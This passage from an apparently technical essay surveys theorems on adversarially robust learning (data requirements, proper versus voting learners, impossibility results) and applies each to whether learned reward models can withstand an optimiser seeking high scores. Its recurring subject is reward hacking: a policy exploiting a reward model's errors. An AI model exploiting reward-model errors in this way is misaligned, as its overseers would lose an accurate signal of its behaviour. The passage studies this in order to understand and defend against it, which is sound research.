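One example is enough for ordinary classification here, so the proof's averaging over possible truths doesn't itself make learning impossible. This distinguishes the proof from the no-free-lunch theorems, which face that objection. The proof also doesn't require a θ chosen to defeat a particular learner. A learner can do better if it starts with correct information about θ, and Schmidt and colleagues mention this as one way around the bound for real images. Another is that real images may have less noise.

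The adversary in the proof is also weak. It applies one shift to each class, calculated from the training sample alone, without using the learner's rule or individual inputs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same bound therefore holds if the class centres move by up to ε per coordinate and nobody attacks individual inputs. This brings the result closer to policy optimisation, which shifts a whole distribution of answers. But the direction of the shift matters a great deal. In the worked example with one training example, changing every coordinate by 0.5 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 255 points out of 10,000.

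The result is solid but limited support for premise 4. Multiplying the number of coordinates by 100 multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten, and a finite number is enough for any fixed problem of this kind. Some other problems need exponentially many examples or cannot be learned robustly at all. The theorem also covers only one family of distributions, whereas the PAC guarantees described earlier hold for every distribution.

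### An assumption that replaces data

A different data distribution can remove the need for extra data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, each input coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class centre with probability ½ + τ, so a small τ means a weak signal. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1 per cent (Theorem 8).

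When d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, a rule with weights copied from one example has an average score of 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so its ordinary error is about one in 30,000. Because every weight is +1 or −1, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000, which makes the rule wrong almost every time. Theorem 9 shows that any learner restricted to weighted sums of this kind needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when ε is comparable to τ. If ε is above 3τ, even unlimited data do not help such a learner, since every weighted sum has a robust error of at least one sixth.

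The remedy is to round each coordinate before classifying, so that values of zero or more become +1 and negative values become −1. A change smaller than 1 cannot flip a sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. By Theorem 10, one example then gives a robust error of at most 1 per cent for every ε below 1. This saves √d examples because rounding uses the fact that genuine inputs take only two values.

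Rounding helps only where that knowledge is correct. Schmidt and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Networks with a fixed rounding-like layer needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Adding the layer to an ordinarily trained network brought it close to the best robustness of the time against moderate changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the layer made no significant difference. Similarly, a reward model that strips out layout before scoring could no longer reward an answer for being in a box, but it would be no better at detecting a wrong answer in the usual format.

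### Image classifiers since 2018

Real images follow neither model exactly. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues caution that most theory in this area relies on such simple artificial distributions, and that most experiments use only images. Still, in their 2018 experiments, Schmidt and colleagues found the pattern that the Gaussian model predicts. They used adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change to each training image and then trains the network on the changed image. On CIFAR-10, the network learned to classify almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it was right 87 per cent of the time without an attack and 47 per cent with one. Since the network could fit the training images robustly, its failure on new ones suggests that it lacked data more than capacity.

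They also trained networks on random subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On MNIST, reaching a given robust accuracy also took more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy, though robust accuracy reached about 90 per cent with the full training set.

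Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed RobustBench, a public catalogue of robust models whose entries for this task date from 2018 to 2024. The attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The most robust model in the catalogue still gets only 75.28 per cent of images right under attack. On unaltered images it gets 93.6 per cent right, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5 per cent.

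Much larger training sets account for part of the rise, though model size and training methods also changed over the same years. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71 per cent with a network trained on 500 million samples. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and image generators produced seven out of every eight samples. A network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7 per cent. More computing power by itself seems to be a poor substitute for more data. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that robust accuracy rises slowly with compute, and that models trained with extra synthetic data gain considerably more from added compute than models trained without it.

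Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited, perfect-quality data. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because they extrapolated it from runs of little more than 10^21 operations.

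Attacked images that no longer clearly show an object of the labelled class help explain the predicted ceiling. Three members of the research team, and GPT-4, tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Average human accuracy was 90.46 per cent, close to the ceiling, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they did not clearly show the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Such an answer counts as an error under corrupted-input risk but may well be correct under error-region risk. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because there were so few judges, all from the team itself. But some of the apparent shortfall in robustness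 evidently comes from the definition of an error, and no amount of data would remove that part.

### Examples without labels

The examples counted in Theorem 6 are labelled, but most of the extra ones do not need labels. In the calculation with d = 10,000, a single labelled example gives a rule that errs on about one input in 20,000. That rule can be used to label nine more inputs, almost certainly all correctly. Averaging all ten examples then gives the robust error of 0.4 per cent, with only one label supplied in advance.

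This method is called self-training, and two 2019 papers proved that it works in the Gaussian model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* shows that one labelled example and on the order of √d unlabelled ones are enough. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed for harder problems, in which ordinary accuracy itself takes more than one label, and found that robust accuracy takes no more labels than ordinary accuracy. The guessed labels only need to be right clearly more often than wrong, because the errors average out. The method still works if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, but the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α.

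Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for an earlier model trained with a similar robust method on only the labelled images. Ordinary self-training on the same images, without a stability requirement, gave 96.4 per cent accuracy without an attack and zero under attack. The extra data therefore helped only when the model was also trained to be robust. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

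For reward learning, this weakens premise 4, at least for worries about rewording. Human judgements are expensive, but a language model can produce unjudged answers and paraphrases in any quantity. A reward model that is mostly right about them could label them itself and then learn to keep its scores stable under rewording. The method offers much less protection against an optimiser that finds new kinds of answers. If the reward model is wrong about those answers, its own labels will repeat the error, and training on them will make its scores consistently wrong.

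### When more data widens a gap

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that extra data does not always bring robust and ordinary models closer together. They compared a robustly trained rule with an ordinarily trained one on unaltered inputs, using the Gaussian model and weights limited to a fixed range. They measured the difference in average loss, where the loss is the negative of the score.

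If a coordinate's average in the training data is smaller than ε, the adversary could cancel that average, so robust training gives the coordinate no weight. Ordinary training still gives it weight. When data are scarce, ordinary training often gets the sign of that weight wrong and gains little from using the coordinate. With more data, it gets the sign right more often, and its advantage over robust training on unaltered inputs grows.

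Whether the gap closes depends on the adversary's strength, ε. If ε is below the true size of every informative coordinate, the averages eventually settle above ε, robust training begins to use the coordinates too, and the gap closes. With coordinates of size 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the gap keeps growing up to at least 37 examples. If ε is larger than every coordinate of θ, the gap grows with each new example.

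In the second case, the adversary can cancel θ itself. By the argument in step 4 above, no rule can then have a robust error below one half, so the task is impossible and more data could not have helped. In the first case, the gap that keeps growing is in the size of the two rules' scores, and the robust rule loses almost no accuracy. With d = 10,000 and ten examples, both rules already classify practically every unaltered input correctly. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel compares accuracy itself and finds that the gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over the years, though it was still about six points in the most recent entries.

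## Hypothesis classes that can be learned robustly only by combining hypotheses

In the Gaussian model, robustness takes more examples than ordinary accuracy, but still a finite number. In a stronger version of premise 4, no amount of data is enough, and a theorem that Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 seems to support that version. The theorem concerns corrupted-input risk, which measures errors against the original input's label. For some hypothesis classes of VC dimension 1, which are about as simple as classes get, no sample size guarantees a low risk if the learner is proper, meaning that it must output a member of the class. The same paper proves that improper learners, which may output any function, such as a majority vote among members, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

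### Three inputs and eight hypotheses

This example uses three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The correct answer is "yes" at all three inputs and throughout their perturbation sets. There are eight hypotheses, one for each subset of the three inputs. For each input in its subset, a hypothesis wrongly answers "no" at a single point in that input's perturbation set. It answers "yes" everywhere else, including at x₁, x₂ and x₃. No two hypotheses err at the same point. Each input belongs to four of the eight subsets, so its perturbation set contains four error points, and there are 12 in all.

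This class has VC dimension 1, because no pair of points can receive all four labelings. If both points are errors of the same hypothesis, every hypothesis gives them the same label. If they are errors of different hypotheses, no hypothesis labels both "no". Every hypothesis labels all other points "yes".

The hypothesis without errors is the intended function, and the other seven are deviant extensions of it. All eight have zero ordinary risk on x₁, x₂ and x₃, so a learner cannot use the labels at those inputs to distinguish them, however many times it sees each label. Under attack, each hypothesis produces a different one of the eight possible combinations of robust successes and failures on the three inputs. The same construction works with any number of inputs, and the VC dimension stays at 1.

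Montasser and colleagues remove most of the hypotheses so that every proper learner fails. In the smallest case, only three hypotheses remain, and each makes an error on exactly one of three inputs. The data distribution puts equal probability on two of these inputs, and the learner does not know which two. This table gives each hypothesis's robust risk.

| Predictor | If x₁ and x₂ occur | If x₁ and x₃ occur | If x₂ and x₃ occur |
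|---|---|---|---|
| Error near x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Error near x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Error near x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Majority vote of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a hypothesis with zero robust risk, so the problem is realisable. Suppose the learner sees only one example, x₁. It knows the perturbation set of x₁, so it can reject the hypothesis with an error there. The other two fit, and the second input is as likely to be x₂ as x₃. A proper learner has to guess between them, and its robust risk averages 1/4.

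For a sample of m examples, the proof uses 3m inputs, hypotheses that each make errors near exactly m of them, and distributions that each cover 2m of them. For every proper learner, at least one of these distributions gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof then joins the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one class, and makes each hypothesis also wrong on the inputs used for every other m. The resulting class has VC dimension 1, and no proper learner can learn it robustly.

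The vote succeeds because at most one of the three hypotheses is wrong at any point. The vote answers "yes" everywhere. A proper learner cannot output this constant function because every remaining hypothesis has an error. The example is somewhat artificial, since anyone who thought of the constant function would have included it in the class. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether realistic classes of neural networks have the same gap between proper and improper learning.

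The distribution in the proof also changes with the sample size. With m = 100, the learner fails because it sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs that occur. If the distribution stays fixed and the learner keeps drawing samples, it sees all 200 after about 1,200 draws on average, and any hypothesis that fits them robustly has zero robust risk. So the theorem shows that for every sample size there is some problem on which the learner fails, which is weaker than showing that the learner fails on a single problem no matter how many samples it draws.

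### From a sample to a vote

The positive theorem holds for every class of finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbation sets. The 2019 proof for realisable problems starts from m examples and builds a vote in six steps.

1. **Build a pool of hypotheses.** For every group of n examples, where n is a constant times d, find a member of the class that is right on all permitted changes of those n examples. This is called robust empirical risk minimisation, and adversarial training is a practical approximation to it.
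2. **Inflate the sample.** Replace each example with all its permitted changes, and give each of them the original label. The result may be infinite.
3. **Reduce it to finitely many cases.** If every hypothesis in the pool treats two of these points alike, right on both or wrong on both, keep only one of them. A finite pool produces finitely many patterns of right and wrong.
4. **Boost.** Boosting combines many moderately accurate rules into an accurate one. However one weights the remaining points, some hypothesis in the pool is wrong on less than a third of the weight. This follows from ordinary PAC learning, by which some n of the points are enough to force that accuracy on any hypothesis that fits them. Those points come from at most n original examples, and the pool contains a hypothesis that is right on all changes of those. Select it, raise the weight of the points it gets wrong, and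 repeat. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the selected hypotheses are right at every point.
5. **Thin out the vote.** A small random selection of these hypotheses changes the share that is right by less than 1/18 at every point. More than half are then still right everywhere, so their majority vote is correct on every permitted change of every training example.
6. **Bound the risk on new examples.** Each voter depends on only n examples, so some number k of the examples determines the whole vote. The other m − k serve as a test. A vote with robust risk above ε passes that test with probability below (1 − ε)^(m − k), and there are at most m^k ways to pick the k examples. Adding up the chances, as in the derivation for finite classes, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

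robust risk ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

Step 6 is a sample compression argument, because a few examples represent the whole predictor. If k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the robust risk is at most 1.9 per cent.

k depends on how many voters step 5 has to keep, and that number is proportional to the dual VC dimension, d*. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and hypotheses exchanged, so it is the largest number of hypotheses on which the inputs produce every pattern of answers. Two partly overlapping intervals on a line have points in both, in only the first, in only the second and in neither. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven stretches, too few for all eight patterns. So d* is 2 for intervals, the same as their VC dimension.

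Up to a constant, the 2019 theorem needs this many examples:

(d · d*/ε) · log(d · d*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ)

For linear rules d* is about as large as d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. When no hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk, the learner can still come within ε of the best robust risk in the class, but the bound then has ε² in place of ε and additional logarithmic factors.

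### Results from 2026: more fits, but no more data

For seven years nobody knew whether robust learning really needed exponentially many examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, have independently proved that it does not. For realisable problems, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any perturbation sets, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate for problems that are not realisable. The papers date from August and September, so others have had little time to check them, but they use different proofs and both are short.

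Both methods are forms of bagging, which fits one hypothesis to each of many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version fits a hypothesis robustly to each of the 2^m subsets of the sample. To bound the risk, they leave out each example in turn and check whether the vote based on the others is robustly correct on it. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails this check. For each of these, fix one permitted change at which the vote is wrong.

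1. A fit whose subset contains an example is right on all changes of that example. Errors at the fixed point therefore come only from subsets that omit the example, and at least half of those subsets must produce one for the vote to fail.
2. So the average fit is wrong at no less than a quarter of the q points, and at least one subset in 16 yields a fit that is wrong at q/5 of them or more.
3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (eq/d)^d patterns of error on q points, so many of these subsets must share a pattern. But a pattern with q/5 errors arises only from subsets that omit all q/5 of the examples concerned, and these make up a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets.
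4. It follows that 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d. The left side grows much faster with q than the right, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

The vote therefore fails on at most 60d of the left-out examples, however large the sample is, and its expected robust risk is at most about 60d/m. For d = 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is 1 per cent. Montasser explains that each robust fit may have an error somewhere near a new input, but fits to different samples tend to err at different points, so only a few are wrong at any one point.

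Montasser's method needs a number of robust fits proportional to the dual VC dimension, d*, and he proves that this is unavoidable for some classes. For those classes, any learner that makes fewer than d* fits has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, no matter how many examples it has. With d = 10, the worst case requires at least 2,047 fits. In ordinary learning, a vote among three hypotheses is enough for the optimal rate.

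These results do not conflict with the Gaussian theorems, because the new bounds have to hold for every distribution. Linear rules on 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so a guarantee for every distribution requires at least thousands of examples even for ordinary accuracy. Knowing that the data were Gaussian cut the requirement to one example for ordinary accuracy and ten for robust accuracy.

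### When one hypothesis is enough

A proper learner does well for some classes, and Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) gave a way to check for this in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They replace each hypothesis with a corrupted version that gives a third output, "always wrong", wherever the adversary can reach both answers. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which these corrupted hypotheses produce every pattern of right and wrong. If this dimension is finite, robust empirical risk minimisation works, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

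For the hypotheses built on three inputs, the ordinary VC dimension is 1 and the adversarial one is at least 3. For linear rules, the two dimensions are equal if the adversary can move an input only a limited distance, measured in any of the usual norms. Corruption turns the boundary of a linear rule into a strip of constant width, and Cullina and colleagues prove that these strips can shatter no more points than the original boundaries can. The adversarial dimension can also be smaller than the ordinary one. If the adversary can change some coordinates without limit, a robust rule has to ignore them, and each ignored coordinate lowers the dimension by 1.

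Limiting each input to at most k permitted changes also helps. Then n examples have at most nk changed versions in total, and a class of VC dimension d can label these in at most about (enk/d)^d ways. Shattering the robust errors on n examples takes 2^n patterns, so n cannot be much larger than d · log k. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved a bound of this form, and a single robust fit achieves it. Going from a thousand permitted rewordings of each answer to a million would only about double the data needed.

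The construction with hidden errors shows why proper learners sometimes cannot avoid this log k factor. With n inputs, it places 2^(n−1) errors in each perturbation set, so if only k changes are permitted, it can use only about log₂ k inputs. Bagging removes the dependence on k, but it requires more fits and produces an improper predictor.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives another learner that needs only one fit. The paper compares the learner with the best robust risk under perturbation sets slightly larger than the adversary's. The learner fits robustly to the larger sets, then outputs at each point the fit's majority answer over a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated errors. The number of examples it needs is linear in the VC dimension but also grows with the number of coordinates. Even with this easier target,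 there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent would be to average its scores over several paraphrases of an answer.

### Which classes are robustly learnable

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning, but not necessary. For instance, if the adversary can change any input into any other, the learner only has to choose between two constant answers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a more natural case: linear rules over infinitely many features, which have infinite VC dimension. If the adversary can change all but 50 of the features at will, only the 50 it cannot change are useful, and a number of examples proportional to 50 is enough.

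The same paper defines a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable. The definition uses a graph in which each node is a set of n labelled examples that some hypothesis labels robustly. An edge joins two nodes if they share all but one example, the two examples that differ have opposite labels, and some point z is a permitted change of both. A learner given the shared examples and then z cannot distinguish the two nodes, so whichever label it predicts is wrong for one of them. Choosing a label for every edge defines a learner. The dimension is the largest n for which every such set of choices leaves some node with errors on at least a third of its examples. The number of examples needed is this dimension divided by ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

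Such a definition answers the question in principle but is hard to apply to a particular class. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension, as he and his co-authors conjectured in 2022. They also proposed a simpler dimension, which remains conjectural.

### From votes to learned rewards

The argument against finite reward data goes from premise 1, that many functions fit the data, to the conclusion that optimisation will exploit the difference between them. The vote shows that this step can fail. In the example with three hypotheses, two still fit after one data point, and the data do not determine which is better, but the combined prediction is right at every point the adversary can reach. A learner does not have to identify the intended function if the functions that fit the data are wrong in different places.

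Premise 4 also loses its strongest support under corrupted-input risk. The impossibility theorem applies to learners that output a single member of the class. Without that restriction, robustness raises the worst-case data requirement by at most a constant factor. Fitting one reward network and optimising against it is proper learning, so the theorem is a reason to fit several networks to different samples of judgements and combine them. Rewards are numbers, so the median of three scores could replace the vote, and one badly mistaken reward model could not move the median outside the range of the other two.

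This protection depends on how developers train the separate models. In the bagging proofs, each model is correct on all permitted changes to its own training examples, which ensures that the models err on different inputs. A learner that fits only the original labels has no such guarantee. In the example with eight hypotheses, it could return the same deviant extension from every subsample, and a vote would then keep all of that extension's errors. Exact robust fitting may also be infeasible for large networks, because adversarial training only approximates it.

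The learner must also know the perturbation sets. Ashtiani and colleagues describe a perturbation set as the user's belief that nearby points share a label, and they doubt that a learner can realistically know the right one. For classes of finite VC dimension, it is enough to know the sets around the training examples, because the methods above use nothing else. For other classes, this may not be enough. Montasser and colleagues give a problem with a long list of input pairs, in which one input of each pair is always labelled "yes" and the other "no". Between the two is a point that the adversary can reach from only one of them, chosen by a coin toss for each pair. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets needs no examples, but one that knows them only around its training examples has to guess for all the other pairs, and its expected robust risk is at least 1/6.

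Every theorem in this section also assumes that the adversary starts from an input drawn from the training distribution and stays within that input's perturbation set. This assumption covers paraphrases of ordinary answers, but not new kinds of answers found by an optimiser.

Finally, the guarantee may be of little use unless the original label stays correct throughout the perturbation set. In the earlier example of two rules that each copy one bit of a string, an adversary who can flip a bit can reverse either rule's answer, so both rules have a corrupted-input risk of 1. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees only a risk close to the best in the class, which here is 1.

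## Robust learning that needs exponentially many samples or is impossible

The guarantees for voting learners hold under corrupted-input risk. Error-region risk is usually a better match for an optimised policy, but under it the number of examples needed grows exponentially in some problems, and in others no number is enough.

### Two rules that no sample can separate

The simplest impossibility proof uses two rules, c₁ and c₂, which copy the first and second bits of a string, respectively. Gourdeau and colleagues call such rules dictators because a single bit determines the output. The first two bits are always equal in the data. The adversary can flip at most one bit.

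1. Choose the true rule by tossing a coin, and use it to label any number of examples. Both rules give every example the same label, so the sample contains no information about the coin. The learner's output h is therefore the same in either case.
2. Take any new input. Flipping its first bit leads to a string z on which c₁ and c₂ disagree, and h can match only one of them there. So the adversary can reach an error of h from this input either when c₁ is true or when c₂ is.
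3. This holds for every input, so R_E(h, c₁) + R_E(h, c₂) is at least 1. Averaged over the coin toss, the robust risk is at least 1/2.

Ordinary learning on the same data takes no examples at all, since either rule has zero ordinary risk.

Steps 2 and 3 are a case of a general inequality, which holds for any two rules and any h:

R_E(c₁, c₂) ≤ R_E(h, c₁) + R_E(h, c₂)

If an adversary can often reach a disagreement between two rules, no single predictor can be robustly right about both. The inequality holds for every h, so improper learners do no better than proper ones. Combining the two rules can be worse than guessing one of them. Suppose the learner answers "yes" only when both bits are 1. It then answers "no" whenever the bits differ, but each original rule answers "yes" in one of those two cases. The adversary can reach both cases from any input, so the combined rule has a robust risk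 of 1 whichever original rule is true. Guessing c₁ gives a robust risk of 1/2 on average.

Voting worked under corrupted-input risk because the learner knew the correct label for every input in each training example's perturbation set. Gourdeau points out that there is no equivalent step here, because the learner would need labels for altered inputs that are not in its sample.

She also raises an objection to the example. If one feature duplicates another, a string in which the two differ may not describe anything real, so it seems unfair to demand a correct answer for it. This objection is good when the two features are, say, the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is much weaker for rewards. A long and inaccurate answer has a true value even if judges have never seen one, and a policy can easily produce one.

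### Guarantees for every distribution

The dictator example generalises to almost every class. Call a class of rules on bit strings trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that give opposite answers on every string. The two constant rules form a trivial class, and one labelled example is enough to distinguish them. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that only trivial classes are efficiently robustly learnable over all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. "Efficiently" means that the number of examples grows at most polynomially with string length, 1/ε and 1/δ.

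The proof uses a pair of rules that behave like the dictators. A non-trivial class contains two rules that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, the rules must switch from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. So there is a string z on which they agree, and flipping one particular bit of z gives a string on which they disagree. The proof then uses a data distribution in which each bit that matters to either rule has the same value as in z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny.

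Suppose 20 bits matter and η is one in a million. With probability 98 per cent, all 1,000 examples in a sample match z on those 20 bits, and the learner then cannot tell which rule is true. Nearly every new input also matches z on those bits, so flipping a single bit can turn it into an input on which the rules disagree. By the inequality above, the learner's robust risk averages at least 0.49.

Five million examples would very probably include the neighbouring pattern and show which rule is correct. The proof then needs a smaller η, so the theorem again uses a different bad distribution for each sample size. Gourdeau notes that a stronger version follows from the dictator argument. If the relevant bits always match z, the learner cannot tell the two rules apart even with an infinite sample.

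Both versions depend on a distribution that hides the one pattern the learner needs. The theorem's relevance to rewards therefore depends on whether reward data hide anything in this way, which the theorem does not address. It does show that a robust guarantee under error-region risk needs some assumption about the distribution. Ordinary PAC learning and robust learning under corrupted-input risk require no such assumption.

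### What each extra flip costs

Under the uniform distribution, every string is equally likely, so the distribution has no hidden structure. Gourdeau and colleagues studied robust learning in this setting for monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest nontrivial rules. A monotone conjunction has a list of positions and outputs "yes" when the bits at those positions are all 1.

The standard learner starts with every position on its list. Whenever an example labelled "yes" has a 0 at some position, the learner deletes that position. It never deletes a position that belongs to the true rule, so it answers "yes" only where the true rule does. For n bits and a true rule of length l, (ln n + ln(1/δ)) · 2^(l+1) uniformly random examples are enough for the learner to find the rule exactly. The table applies this bound to strings of 1,000 bits, with δ = 0.01 and an adversary that can flip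 10 bits (about log₂ 1,000).

| Length of the true rule | Strings with the label "yes" | Strings that 10 flips can turn into a "yes" | Examples enough to find the rule exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | all | about 23,600 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 59% | about 24 million |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.1% | about 25 trillion |

Short rules are easy to learn robustly because positive examples are common. Long rules are easy because "no" is almost always the right answer, even after the adversary flips bits. For a rule of length 40, the learner will probably never see a positive example and will go on answering "no" to practically everything. A random string has only about 20 of the 40 relevant bits set to 1, so this adversary's 10 flips rarely set all the others to 1. The learner's robust risk is therefore at most about 0.1 per cent, even though its finite data haven't identified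 which 40 positions matter.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound from rules that have about twice as many positions as the adversary has flips. Take two rules with no position in common, each answering "yes" only when all 20 of its bits are 1. There is an 83 per cent chance that neither rule answers "yes" on any of 100,000 random examples, and the sample then looks the same whichever rule is true. On more than half of all strings, though, at least 10 of the second rule's bits are already 1, so an adversary with 10 flips can set the rest and produce a string that the second rule labels "yes" and the first almost always labels "no". By the paper's bound, the learner's average robust risk is therefore at least about 0.2, while a rule that always answers "no" has an ordinary risk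 of about one in a million.

In general, an adversary with ρ flips forces the learner to use at least 2^(κρ) examples, for any κ below 2 and long enough strings. Each additional flip therefore multiplies the data requirement by nearly four. If ρ is log₂ n, then 4^ρ is n², which is still a polynomial. If ρ grows faster than log n, the requirement outgrows every polynomial. The 2019 paper had already located this threshold from both sides, with a proof that polynomially many examples are enough when the number of flips is at most a constant times log n. The lower bound also applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including linear rules. (A learner that can ask for the labels of strings it chooses escapes the difficulty, because n questions identify a conjunction exactly.)

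The positive result holds not only for the uniform distribution but for every distribution in which two strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor of each other. This condition excludes the distributions used in the impossibility proofs, since a string that is common in the data cannot have a neighbour that is almost absent from it. In 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues extended the result to k-decision lists, which are chains of if-then tests on at most k bits each. For k = 2 and uniform data, their bound is polynomial in 1/ε, but its degree is about 16,000. They asked whether a learner designed for robustness could do better, since theirs runs an ordinary learner with a very small error target. They also left open whether every efficient ordinary learner can withstand log n flips under the uniform distribution, as it could in all the classes studied by then.

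### Tiny error regions close to almost every input

In 2019, Diochnos and colleagues proved a more general bound than the one for conjunctions, using a geometric property of some high-dimensional distributions called concentration of measure. In a concentrated distribution, almost all of the probability lies close to any region that contains even a small share of it. Examples in high dimensions include Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube, and strings of independent bits.

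The argument goes as follows.

1. Given a learner that uses m examples, pick two rules in the class that disagree on a region of probability 1/(100m). The class must be rich enough to contain such a pair.
2. With probability at least 99 per cent, no example falls in the region, and the learner cannot tell the rules apart. Whatever it outputs is wrong on at least half of the region for one of them.
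3. So for some true rule, with a probability of nearly one half, the learner is left with an ordinary risk of at least 1/(200m). For large m this is an excellent result by ordinary standards.
4. Because the distribution is concentrated, small changes carry almost every input into the region where the learner is wrong. Its error-region risk is then close to 1.

To illustrate the fourth step with numbers, let inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each an independent standard normal variable. The typical length of an input is then √10,000 = 100. Suppose the learner is wrong exactly where the first coordinate exceeds some cut-off t, so that the error region lies on one side of a flat boundary. An input with first coordinate x₁ is t − x₁ away from this region. Since x₁ is above −2.33 for 99 per cent of inputs, a move of t + 2.33 is enough to take any of them into the error region.

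| Probability of the error region | Cut-off t | Move that reaches it from 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 6.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 7.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.61 | 7.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 9.4 |
| 10⁻⁶⁹ | 17.6 | 19.9 |

If a model errs on one input in a million, 99 per cent of inputs are close to an error, within a distance of 7.1, or about 7 per cent of an input's typical length. Collecting a hundred times more data might reduce the error rate to one in a hundred million, but that would raise the distance only to 7.9. To keep an adversary who can move each input by up to 20 from succeeding on 99 per cent of inputs, the learner would have to reduce its error rate to about 10⁻⁶⁹.

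An error region with a flat boundary is also the best case for the learner. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no region of the same probability is harder to reach, so the distances in the table are enough to reach an error region of any shape with that probability.

The exponential bound arises because the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/probability. If the adversary may move inputs by a small share s of their typical length, the learner needs at least 2^(c·s²·n) examples, where n is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. This holds even if the learner is allowed a robust error of up to 90 per cent and may miss that target 49 per cent of the time. Under error-region risk the true rule always has a risk of zero, so a high robust error cannot be explained by the lack of a better rule in the class.

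For strings of bits, the bound is weaker than the one for conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues calculate it as 2^(cρ²/n) for a constant c, which is barely informative until ρ reaches about √n. With 10,000 bits that is 100 flips, whereas the bound for conjunctions is already informative at 10. But the concentration argument behind this weaker bound covers many more classes and distributions.

### Reaching an error and finding it

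The 7.1 in the table is the length of a move in exactly the right direction. A move of the same length in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by only 0.07, so an adversary that does not know where the error region is could try a great many random moves without success.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether limits on computing time might protect a learner. They proved that if inputs have n independent coordinates and a hypothesis has a constant error rate, such as 1 per cent, an efficient attack can make it err on almost every input by changing on the order of √n coordinates. If the error rate falls as n grows, it must fall more slowly than (log n)/√n for the attack to change only a vanishing share of the coordinates. The proof therefore does not cover the very rare errors in the exponential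 lower bound.

The attack also needs to query both the true rule and the learned one to detect errors. An optimiser working against a reward model can query only the learned reward, but it searches for high scores rather than errors in general, which gives it guidance that the attack lacks.

### Precision, typical rules and missing examples

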